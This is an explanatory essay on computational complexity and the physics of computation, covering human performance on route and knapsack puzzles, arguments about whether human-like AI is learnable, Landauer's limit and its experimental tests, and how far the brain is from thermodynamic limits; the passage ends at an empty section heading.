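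A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and a computer can quickly translate every other question in NP into it. The travelling salesman question is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many kinds of scheduling and packing. Computer scientists call finding the shortest tour NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, rather than NP-complete, because it isn't a yes-or-no question.

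Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some questions have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. Nobody has proved this, but one reason they believe it is that decades of work have produced no fast method for any NP-complete problem.

Raye writes that if P ≠ NP, the resulting limit on efficient problem-solving holds for every possible reasoner. That needs another premise, because P and NP concern the number of steps an ordinary computer takes. A physical process could need far fewer steps, even if it couldn't solve any problem that an ordinary computer can't. Quantum computers seem to have this advantage on some problems, though experts don't expect them to solve NP-complete problems quickly. There is no good evidence that brains have such an advantage.

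### Why faster machines help so little

In 1962, Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the shortest tour without checking tours one by one. It finds the shortest route through each small group of cities, then uses those results to find the shortest routes through larger groups. With 20 cities this takes less than a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds, but each extra city roughly doubles the number of groups.

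Suppose a computer can solve a problem with 40 items in one day, and each extra item doubles the work. Then 50 items take almost three years, and 60 take about 2,900 years. A machine a million times faster could do 60 items in about a day, because 20 doublings multiply the work by 1,048,576. The speed-up therefore gains only 20 items, and another million-fold speed-up would gain only 20 more. If the work grew with the square of the number of items instead, the first speed-up would raise the one-day limit from 40 items to 40,000.

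A better method can therefore save far more time than a faster machine. P ≠ NP would rule out methods whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but it would not rule out methods whose number of steps grows much more slowly than doubling with each added item.

### Easy cases and good approximations

P ≠ NP would mean that no fast method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, but many individual cases may be easy. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest tour goes round it. If a few cities lie inside the circle, there are methods whose running time grows exponentially only with the number of those cities.

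We can also often accept a tour that is slightly too long. For cities on a flat map, methods that are fast in the technical sense can guarantee a tour within any chosen margin of the shortest, such as 1%. But if the costs can be any numbers, as airfares might be, no fast method can guarantee a tour that costs less than even a thousand times the cheapest, assuming P ≠ NP.

Some programs find exact answers to very large problems. In 2006, David Applegate and his colleagues used a program called Concorde to find a tour of 85,900 points in a circuit layout and prove that no shorter one exists. Concorde can prove that every tour with certain features is longer than one it has already found, which lets it discard all of them at once. The calculation took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many processors. The same approach is not guaranteed to work on another problem of that size.

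### How people find short routes

People are good at small route puzzles. In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod had people draw tours through 10 or 20 dots. According to Ormerod and Chronicle, the worst tours were less than 1% longer than the estimated optimum, and the best were within 0.3%. The best tours from a program that always moves to the nearest unvisited dot were on average 7.3% longer than the optimum, and those from two better programs were just over 2% longer.

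But the puzzles suited human vision. The experimenters had made most of the 10-dot puzzles by arranging dots in a circle and moving one to five of them inside. The shortest tour never crosses itself, so it must visit the outer dots in order. With nine dots outside and one inside, this leaves nine possible tours instead of 181,440. Ormerod and Chronicle later asked 24 students to rate finished tours as figures, and the students gave the shortest tours the best ratings. People may therefore find short tours by looking for a good shape.

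An early study found that people spend about the same time per dot however many dots there are, but it had only six participants, three of whom were its authors. Dry, Lee and colleagues tested this more carefully in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006). They had 40 people each solve 12 typical random puzzles of different sizes, from 10 to 120 dots, without a time limit. Each extra dot added about 1.7 seconds. Five other people traced finished tours so that the experimenters could subtract drawing time, which left about one second of thinking per dot. Nearly proportional growth in thinking time was over 2,000 times more likely to explain the results than growth with the square of the number of dots.

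The running time of every known exact method grows faster than this, but people weren't finding the shortest tours. With more than 70 dots, their tours were about 11% longer than the shortest possible, whereas the best simple programs of the 1980s already came within 2% or 3%. People avoid the rapid growth in time by accepting an approximate answer, which programs can do too.

The skill is also quite specific. When Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, asked people to find the longest tour, participants did worse than a simple program that keeps moving to the farthest point. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, gave people maps of 50 cities with a penalty for travelling between cities of different colours, so the tour that looked shortest on the screen was no longer necessarily the best. People's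 errors ranged from 3% to 32%. Several participants changed colour only twice per tour, while one did so 22 times on average.

### Packing a knapsack

The knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard, is to find the most valuable set of items that does not exceed a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight such puzzles, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. People found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, compared with an expected 10% from random search. Their sets averaged 97.4% of the best possible value, but even a randomly filled knapsack would have reached 85.3%.

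Murawski and Bossaerts measured how hard each puzzle was for a "greedy" method, which keeps adding the item with the most value per kilogram that still fits. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kilograms, and there is one 6-kilogram item worth $12 and two 5-kilogram items worth $9 each. The greedy method takes the 6-kilogram item and has no room for another, so it gets $12 instead of $18. If someone puts in one of the 5-kilogram items first, the greedy method adds the other and finds the best set. This puzzle has a hardness of one because someone has to choose one item before the greedy method can find the best set. People succeeded less often on puzzles with a higher hardness, and also on those with more items.

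Another method, dynamic programming, solves these puzzles quickly but needs much more working memory than people have. For the first puzzle, it needs about 109 bits. A puzzle's difficulty for this method did not predict people's success.

Participants who found the best set seemed not to realise it. This makes sense, because adding up the value of a set is easy, but showing that no other set is worth more can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

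These results came from only eight puzzles of one kind, so they might not apply to other problems. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, therefore compared yes-or-no versions of three problems: routes through 20 cities, knapsacks with six items, and logic puzzles in which people set five variables to "on" or "off" to satisfy a list of conditions. They measured how strict each puzzle's requirements were. For example, if the allowed tour length is generous, the answer is almost certainly yes, and if it is very short, almost certainly no. Computers tend to need the most time in between, where both answers are about equally likely.

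People made more mistakes on these in-between puzzles in all three tasks. They also spent longer on them in the route and logic tasks, where they could choose how long to work. A second measure, the gap between the target and the best achievable result, explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between route puzzles and 47% between knapsack puzzles, but only 17% between logic puzzles.

So the features that make a puzzle hard for computers also make it hard for people. But these experiments don't show how human effort grows with size, because each kind of puzzle had a fixed number of cities, items or variables. The puzzles were also tiny for a computer, since six items can form only 64 sets. Anyone who can roughly estimate the best result will make the most mistakes when the target is close to it, whatever method they use. But Franco and colleagues do have evidence against blind trial and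 error, because the size of the gap between the target and the best result affected people's performance even on puzzles with no solution.

### Theories of the mind that would take too long

Psychologists often explain a mental ability as calculating a best answer, such as the most probable explanation of everything a person has seen. In many of these theories, the calculation is intractable. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defends the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people can only have mental abilities that a brain with limited time and memory could carry out. If she is right, a theory that requires intractable computation cannot be literally true. Her slides for *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij 2018) cite an essay by Aaronson, who argues that the time and memory a computation needs matter to philosophy as well as to engineers.

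The thesis allows for some NP-hard problems. Van Rooij includes those whose difficulty explodes only with a feature that stays small in everyday life. In route puzzles, one such feature is the number of dots inside the circle, so a brain could find an exact solution when there are few of them.

Defenders of these theories often reply that people don't do the calculation and only behave as if they did. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) examines this reply. The reply cannot fully defend a theory, because a mental shortcut that always gave the same answers as an intractable calculation would be a fast method for a problem that has none. The shortcut must sometimes give different answers, and a good theory should predict when it does.

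### Whether learning to be human-like is intractable

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, applied similar reasoning to AI. They claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program of limited length that chooses appropriate behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The argument goes like this:

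1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that always finds such a program if there is one.
2. Consider another task. A solver sees examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and knows that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to find out which. Van Rooij and her co-authors rely on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara that this task is intractable.
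3. Give these examples to Ingenia's method. If it finds a program that beats chance, the first possibility is true. If it doesn't, the second is.
4. Ingenia's method would then solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 3. Ingenia's method had to learn only from examples of human behaviour, but the examples in step 3 can come from any process a fast program can generate, so a method that works on human behaviour may fail on them.

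The mathematics isn't specific to people, so the same proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. But neural networks have learned to do this. The proof would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. Human behaviour, like these images, has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of the game.

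A possible defense of the proof is that people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that predicting such messages is not a natural or interesting test of human-like AI. Learning may also become easier if the data include people's intermediate steps.

Guerzhoy's objection seems right to the extent that the theorem concerns learning in general, and applying it to human behaviour would require further evidence. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk on the theorem states the result more carefully: learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learning systems do have built-in assumptions. For example, image-recognition networks often have a structure that suits natural images. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like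 AI is feasible, and human behaviour as a whole may still be very hard to learn. AI systems that prove new theorems don't settle this, because a system can be good at mathematics without behaving like a person.

### What a superintelligence could still do

If P ≠ NP and no physical process can solve NP-hard problems quickly, no superintelligence will have a fast method that always finds the shortest tour or the best way to fill a knapsack. Raye accepts that it might have better rules of thumb than people do, but points out that this would not change how hard the problems are in general. Well-designed encryption may also remain infeasible to break, but this requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a good code has to be hard to break in almost every case, and P ≠ NP guarantees only that some cases are hard.

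The limit also applies to mathematics. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-complete. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel considered a machine that could decide this in a number of steps proportional to the length, or to its square. He thought such a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. If P ≠ NP, no machine can do this for every statement. As far as anyone knows, human mathematicians can't do it either, and AI systems have already found new proofs without such a method.

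A machine can be far better than people at a task without being perfect at it. Perfect play in chess is provably intractable as the board gets larger, whether or not P equals NP, and nobody has worked it out even for the ordinary board. Yet chess programs have been better than the best human players for about two decades. Similarly, the 109 bits of memory that make dynamic programming infeasible for people are trivial for a computer. Raye expects a superintelligence to avoid this kind of weakness easily, along with fatigue and motivated reasoning.

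How much people's solutions could be improved depends on the task. In the largest route puzzles, people's tours were about 11% longer than the estimated optimum, so a perfect planner could shorten them by only about 10%. In the knapsack experiment, perfect choices could increase the average value by less than 3%. There may be much more room for improvement in mathematics and science, where a slightly better search can find a proof or a drug that everyone else has missed.

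## What thermodynamics charges for computation, in theory and in the laboratory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases some heat, however well engineers design the machine. The minimum for one bit, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The formula doesn't depend on what the memory is made of, so if Landauer was right, the limit applies to neurons as well as transistors.

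### Where kT ln 2 comes from

A single gas molecule in a box could serve as a memory that holds a 0 when the molecule is in the left half and a 1 when it is in the right half. Resetting the memory to 0 means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. A piston that moves in slowly from the right will do this. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so halving the volume takes work, equal to kT ln 2. The molecule's average energy is unchanged at the end, so all this work passes into the surroundings as heat.

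Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the minimum heat released by resetting a bit in any memory. The entropy of a system with several equally likely states is k times the natural logarithm of their number. A bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has none, so a reset lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

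The theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature, and 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (310 K). At this minimum, one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature.

Resetting the bit takes energy because we don't know its value. If we knew that the molecule was on the right, we could in principle move it to the left without compressing anything or using any energy. But then we would have a record of where it had been, and clearing that record would take kT ln 2 of energy.

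The same reasoning gives a minimum for the heat released by a whole computation. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, consider a machine that keeps its output and discards everything else. It must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit by which the information in the input exceeds that in the output. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two random inputs carry 2 bits of information. The output is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it carries about 0.81 bits. The gate therefore loses about 1.19 bits and must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

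D'Ambrosia and his colleagues apply the formula to fitting a straight line to data. If each of 1,000 data points carries 30 bits of information and the slope carries at most 30, the minimum energy required is less than 10^-16 joules, almost all of it for erasing the data.

### How the limit disposes of Maxwell's demon

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature guarding a door between two chambers of gas. This "demon" would let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, making one chamber hot and the other cold. An engine could then run on a temperature difference that took no work to create, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

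Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in 1929. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which half the molecule is in. It then lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side, like a piston. The expansion converts kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work, and the demon can start again. Szilard thought that measuring the molecule's position must produce enough entropy to offset this, and Léon Brillouin later argued for a similar view.

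Landauer linked the unavoidable release of heat to erasure. Charles Bennett, his colleague at IBM, argued in 1982 that a measurement need not use up any energy in principle. But after measuring, the demon has "left" or "right" in its memory. To repeat the cycle indefinitely, it has to clear that memory, which takes at least as much work as the demon gained. A demon with plenty of blank memory could keep going for a while, but it would use up the blank memory as a kind of fuel. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, note that Oliver Penrose, Roger Penrose's brother, had reached the same solution independently.

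Physicists have since built versions of Szilard's engine. According to *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, Koski and his colleagues made one from a single electron that could be on either of two tiny metal islands. At about 0.1 K, the engine extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work per bit.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) describes an objection to this solution by John Earman and John Norton. They argue that if physicists derive Landauer's limit from the second law, they cannot then use it to defend the second law against the demon. That seems right, but the objection applies only to this use of the limit. Anyone who accepts the second law still has to accept that resetting an unknown bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

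David Reeb and Michael Wolf also derived the limit without assuming the second law. They assumed that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory, and that both evolve together according to quantum mechanics. Most reported violations of the limit come from dropping one of these assumptions. For example, if the surroundings already contain information about the bit, erasing the bit can release less heat. Chattopadhyay and his colleagues also describe a scheme that uses angular momentum from a collection of spinning particles, instead of energy, to erase information.

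### Computing without erasing

Because the limit applies to erasure, a computer could avoid it by never erasing anything. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit if they are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the inputs. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. Toffoli gates can do everything ordinary gates can.

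This seems only to postpone the problem, since the computer would fill up with old inputs and intermediate results. Bennett found a way round this in 1973:

1. Run the computation, saving everything that an ordinary computer would overwrite.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards. Each step undoes an earlier one, so the saved results return to blanks.

The computer ends with only the input and the answer in memory. It has taken about twice as many steps and needed much more memory, but it hasn't erased anything. Clearing the answer later to free memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit of the answer, rather than per step of the calculation.

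Experiments support the idea that an operation can release less than kT ln 2 of energy if it erases no information. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge slowly through a resistor. When they erased no information, the process released much less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a loss of only 0.01 kT for a bit stored with an energy of 30 kT.

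Building a useful reversible computer is much harder. An ordinary chip typically stores a 1 as charge on a capacitor and changes it to a 0 by draining the charge, which wastes the stored energy as heat. A reversible chip changes its voltages gradually, so most of the energy returns to the power supply for reuse. The loss per step falls roughly in proportion to the speed, so a chip that wastes a tenth as much energy per step runs at about a tenth of the speed. Buyers would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

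In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered part of its energy, but the leading AI systems of 2026 still run on conventional chips. D'Ambrosia and colleagues mention that reversible versions of common learning algorithms exist, but analyse the irreversible versions, citing the difficulties of reversible computing.

Running a computer at a lower temperature saves energy only if its surroundings are already cold. At 3 K, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit is a hundredth of what it is at 300 K. But in a room at 300 K, even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to remove each joule of that heat, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. In deep space, the background temperature of 2.7 K would lower the limit to 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. Brains have to stay near 310 K, so they cannot save energy this way.

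### Testing the limit on single bits

Nobody tested the limit directly for half a century, because 10^-21 joules is too little heat to measure with a thermometer. Experiments became possible when physicists learned to calculate work and heat from the motion of a single particle and the forces on it.

In 2012 Bérut and his colleagues measured the heat released by erasing one bit, stored as the position of a glass bead 2 micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, which created two wells where the bead tended to stay. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the energy barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well, and raised the barrier again.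 They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting. As they slowed the process, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

The bead ended up in the correct well at most about 95% of the time. An unreliable reset erases less than one bit, so its minimum heat is lower. The formula that Bérut and colleagues use gives a minimum of 0.49 kT for a 95% success rate, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect reset. They did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, but estimated from simulations that it was small.

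Jun and colleagues achieved complete erasure in 2014. They replaced the laser wells with a feedback system. A camera located a 200-nanometre particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer set voltages that pushed the particle as two wells would have. This let them use a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to stop accidental jumps between the wells. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure, they found that it required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, which agrees with the predicted 0.693 kT.

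The researchers also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not push the particle to one side. The particle ended up in either well at random, so the number of possible states did not fall, and the process took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of energy. This is good evidence that the heat comes from erasure rather than from moving the particle around. Single erasures sometimes took less energy than the limit, and a few even drew energy from the water. This is consistent with the theory, because the limit applies to the average.

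Hong and his colleagues tested the limit in 2016 on nanomagnets, which are closer to the magnetic bits that store data on hard disks. They used one magnetic field to remove the barrier between the two directions of magnetisation and another to push the magnets in the chosen direction. They tracked the change in magnetisation using light reflected from the magnets, and calculated the energy loss from it. The loss was a few times 10^-21 joules per bit, consistent with the limit.

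Other groups have extended the tests to quantum systems. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) found that the principle, once modified to include quantum information, holds for a single trapped ion. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues studied two clouds of rubidium atoms at 49 billionths of a kelvin. They quickly raised a barrier between the clouds and tracked them for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the memory and the rest as its surroundings, and tested an equation relating the memory's change in entropy to the energy passing into the surroundings and the correlations between memory and surroundings.

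The measurements agreed with theory, and the energy passing into the surroundings mattered much less than the growing correlations. But Aimet and colleagues tested the general theory behind the limit rather than the limit itself, because they did not erase a bit.

These experiments show that very different devices can get very close to kT ln 2. They can't show that no future device will go below it, since that conclusion rests on thermodynamics. They also leave out the energy their equipment used. Jun and his colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded their camera, computer and lamp, which used vastly more energy than the particle.

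### What speed and reliability cost

The first tests came close to the limit only by working slowly. Jun and his colleagues found that the work required above the limit was inversely proportional to the time taken. With a cycle of about 15 seconds, the average work was 2.1 kT, three times the limit. The extra work also depends on the procedure. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) calculates that one published procedure would need about 2,000 times as much extra work as the best possible one of the same duration.

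Faster devices can erase bits more efficiently. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating lever in air, which loses much less energy to friction than a bead in water. Slow erasure came within 1% of the Landauer limit, and according to their fit, erasing the bit in about 9 milliseconds takes 1.1 kT of work.

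They then made the erasure so fast that the lever had no time to pass its heat to the air. In the ideal, frictionless case, squeezing two possible states into one then doubles the lever's temperature, which takes kT of work instead of kT ln 2, or 44% more. At these speeds, the simplest procedure often left the lever in the wrong state. Barros and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on a simulation of the lever to find better procedures. For an erasure lasting about a millisecond, the network's procedure needed a quarter of the work. Across fast erasures, its procedures failed only 0.1% to 1% of the time.

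Reliability also requires physical resources. In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, Neri and López-Suárez (2016) reset a bit in a micromechanical device and related the heat it produced to the probability of error. Reducing that probability to exactly zero would be equivalent to cooling something to absolute zero, which, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, takes unlimited time, energy or control-system complexity.

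Some designs cannot reach high reliability. AlMasri (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat*, analysed a theoretical device that represents 0 and 1 by different temperatures. Random fluctuations in a small heat store cause a minimum error rate, which releasing more heat does not reduce.

A bit also has to last until it is needed. In the 2012 experiment, the bead stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds on average when the barrier was high, but only about 10 seconds when it was low. A computer with billions of bits needs much higher barriers to run for years without errors. In principle, the computer could recover the energy that goes into these barriers, but ordinary chips waste it. Jun and his colleagues wrote in 2014 that the most efficient switching operations at the time used about 1,000 kT.

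### Mismatch cost

Even a slow and reliable computer would usually dissipate more energy than the Landauer limit. The physicist David Wolpert and his colleagues have studied one reason, called mismatch cost. A device can reach the limit only for a particular mix of inputs, and it wastes energy on any other mix.

If the molecule's box has a partition in the middle and the molecule is on the left 90% of the time, this memory holds only 0.47 bits, so the ideal reset releases 0.47 kT ln 2 of heat. A device designed for equally common 0s and 1s instead removes the partition, which lets the molecule spread through the whole box, and then pushes in the piston. This always releases the full kT ln 2. The difference, 0.53 kT ln 2, is the mismatch cost, and it arises because removing the partition erases the information that the molecule was probably on the left already.

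In general, let *q* be the mix of inputs on which a device wastes the least energy, and *p* the mix it actually receives. The mismatch cost is kT × [D(*p*‖*q*) − D(*p*′‖*q*′)], where *p*′ and *q*′ are the corresponding mixes of outputs. D measures how different two mixes are and is zero if they are the same. A computation can never make two mixes more different, so the mismatch cost is never negative.

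Real computers can hardly avoid this heat loss, because the same circuit has to handle whatever program the user runs and because their parts work separately. If two bits are always equal, a device that handles them together can use one to set the other to 0 without having to dissipate heat, and then erase only the remaining one. Two separate devices would erase both bits and dissipate heat for each. The same should be true of a brain if its parts are fixed while the situations it faces keep changing.

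### Neural networks and the price of memory

The limit applies to erasing stored bits, so a device that computes without storing any might escape it. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, showed that an idealised neural network can avoid the limit when answering questions, but not when learning.

In an ordinary neural network, each layer of artificial neurons calculates its values from those of the layer before. Tkachenko imagines a physical network in which a kind of spring connects each neuron to the value this calculation would give. The spring stretches if the neuron has any other value, so the network has the least energy when every neuron is correct. Each input has exactly one such state. If the input changes slowly, the network stays in its lowest-energy state as that state shifts. This takes no net work, however large the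 network is.

Landauer's limit does not apply while the network computes an answer, because the network never has to settle into one of two stable states, as a digital bit does. Writing that answer over an old one in a digital memory would still dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

At the highest useful speed, the network needs about kT of energy for each neuron in its widest layer. Tkachenko compared this with a language model that has 65 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. To the nearest power of ten, today's hardware uses about 1 joule per token (a word or part of a word). An irreversible digital computer working at the Landauer limit would use about 10^-8 joules, and the ideal physical network about 10^-14. Most of the difference between the last two is because the digital computer uses energy for every operation, while the physical network uses it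 only for neurons whose values change.

Learning is different because it changes the parameters permanently. Tkachenko found that this takes at least a few kT of energy per parameter, however slowly it happens. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the minimum for all of training would be only about 10^-8 joules.

Tkachenko tested the theory only in simulations, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the work came within 4% of the predicted minimum. When there was too little work to overcome thermal noise, accuracy collapsed. The estimates leave out the energy needed to store the parameters after training, as well as the energy for control, measurement and error correction, which use most of the energy in real machines. The theory doesn't yet cover attention, a central part of modern language models. Each physical network would also need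 its own training, whereas a trained digital model is easy to copy. So the result doesn't establish how efficient a practical machine could be, but it does show that kT ln 2 per operation is not a minimum for all computation.

### Ceilings on speed and memory

Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information it can hold. In the table, *m* is mass, *E* is energy, *R* is radius, *c* is the speed of light, *h* is Planck's constant, and *ħ* is *h* divided by 2π.

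| Limit | What it restricts | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin theorem (1998) | Steps per second | 4E/*h* | 5.4 × 10^50 for 1 kg |
| Bremermann's limit (1962) | Bits processed per second | *mc*²/*h* | 1.4 × 10^50 for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein bound (1981) | Bits inside a sphere | 2πRE/(ħ*c* ln 2) | 2.6 × 10^42 for a 1.5 kg brain with a radius of 6.7 cm |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop (2000) | Steps per second and bits for 1 kg in 1 litre | 4*mc*²/*h* steps; entropy/(*k* ln 2) bits | 5.4 × 10^50 steps and 2 × 10^31 bits |

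Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its minimum needs at least *h*/4E seconds to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. The value in the table assumes that all the energy in the mass, E = *mc*², goes into computing. Hans Bremermann had made the same assumption, but his figure is four times lower because his argument was rougher. One joule would allow about 6 × 10^33 steps per second. The theorem limits the speed of computation, not its energy consumption, because the system does not use this energy up.

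Seth Lloyd asked what a computer would be like if it reached these limits. His "laptop" would have to turn its whole mass into radiation and particles at more than 500 million kelvins, and something would have to stop it exploding. It would hold far fewer bits than the Bekenstein bound allows, because the bound covers any possible arrangement of matter and energy, while Lloyd calculated the entropy of this hot mixture. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and heat and materials will constrain any computer people might actually build long before these limits do.

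If the Bekenstein bound is right, a brain has at most about 2^(2.6 × 10^42) states that any measurement could tell apart. A brain with finitely many such states could not store a quantity with infinitely many usable digits, as Siegelmann's most powerful networks would have to do to compute what a Turing machine cannot. Jacob Bekenstein based the bound on the thermodynamics of black holes, and nobody has tested it directly.

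## How close the brain comes to the thermodynamic limit

The human brain makes up roughly 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In an adult this is about 20 watts, nearly all of which leaves the brain as heat. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

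This is an upper limit, and the brain may erase far fewer bits. A 20-watt light bulb at body temperature has the same limit, although it computes nothing. Brain cells also use energy to make proteins, repair themselves and stay electrically charged between signals.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked several physicists whether this ceiling shows how powerful a computer would need to be to match the brain. He reasoned that the brain performs at most about 10^22 erasures per second, and that a computer probably needs no more than one arithmetic operation to reproduce whatever the brain does with each erasure. If so, 10^22 operations per second would be enough to match the brain.

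In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel accepts the thermodynamic limit but thinks it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near it. He says the vast majority of what goes on in a brain generates entropy without contributing to any computation. Even the nerves that carry a simple command, such as to kick a leg, use far more energy than the limit requires for so few bits.

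In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies mismatch cost, called the calculation a legitimate first pass but thought a rigorous version would take a large research project. The brain continually receives new inputs and does many computations at once, while Landauer's limit concerns the drop in entropy at each step. He too expected the true amount of computation to be much smaller. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan more bluntly compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election.

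### The price of a bit in a nerve cell

To find out how far a brain is from the limit, researchers have to measure information as well as energy. Simon Laughlin and two colleagues did this for the blowfly's eye in 1998. They already knew how much information several types of retinal cell transmit. They used electrical recordings to calculate how many ions cross the cell membrane during a signal and how much energy the cell needs to pump them back.

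Cells get the energy for this from ATP, a molecule that releases about 5 × 10^-20 joules or somewhat more when a cell breaks it down. Laughlin and his colleagues found that the light-sensitive cells use between a million and ten million ATP molecules per bit. A million molecules release about 5 × 10^-14 joules, more than ten million times the Landauer limit.

Passing a bit across a single synapse takes less energy, but the reported figures differ. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), including Laughlin, put it at more than 100,000 ATP molecules. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, gives about 10^5 kT, which is closer to 10,000 molecules. Even the lower figure is over 100,000 times the limit. Karbowski also estimates that a synapse needs about 5 × 10^6 kT to acquire one bit during learning, about seven million times the limit.

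Most of this energy goes into moving ions. A neuron signals by letting sodium ions flow in, and its pumps then push them out again, using one ATP molecule for every three ions. David Attwell and Laughlin based an energy budget for the brain on this in 2001. They calculated how many sodium ions enter a cell and then how much ATP it takes to remove them, as *Efficient Coding and Energy Efficiency Are Promoted by Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents in Neuronal Network* describes. In rodent grey matter, they attributed 47% of signalling energy to spikes and 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on the receiving cells.

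A neuron needs so many ions partly to overcome noise. If it estimates a quantity by adding up many unreliable inputs, quadrupling the inputs halves the error. This gives the neuron only one extra bit but takes four times as much energy. Karbowski notes that heat is not the main source of noise for a whole neuron, so a signal strong enough to stand out from thermal noise alone may still be too weak to use.

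Laughlin and his colleagues found that weak, low-capacity pathways use less energy per bit to transmit information, which favours spreading information over many of them. A brain can save energy through good design and still use millions of times more than the thermodynamic limit requires.

### Computing and communicating

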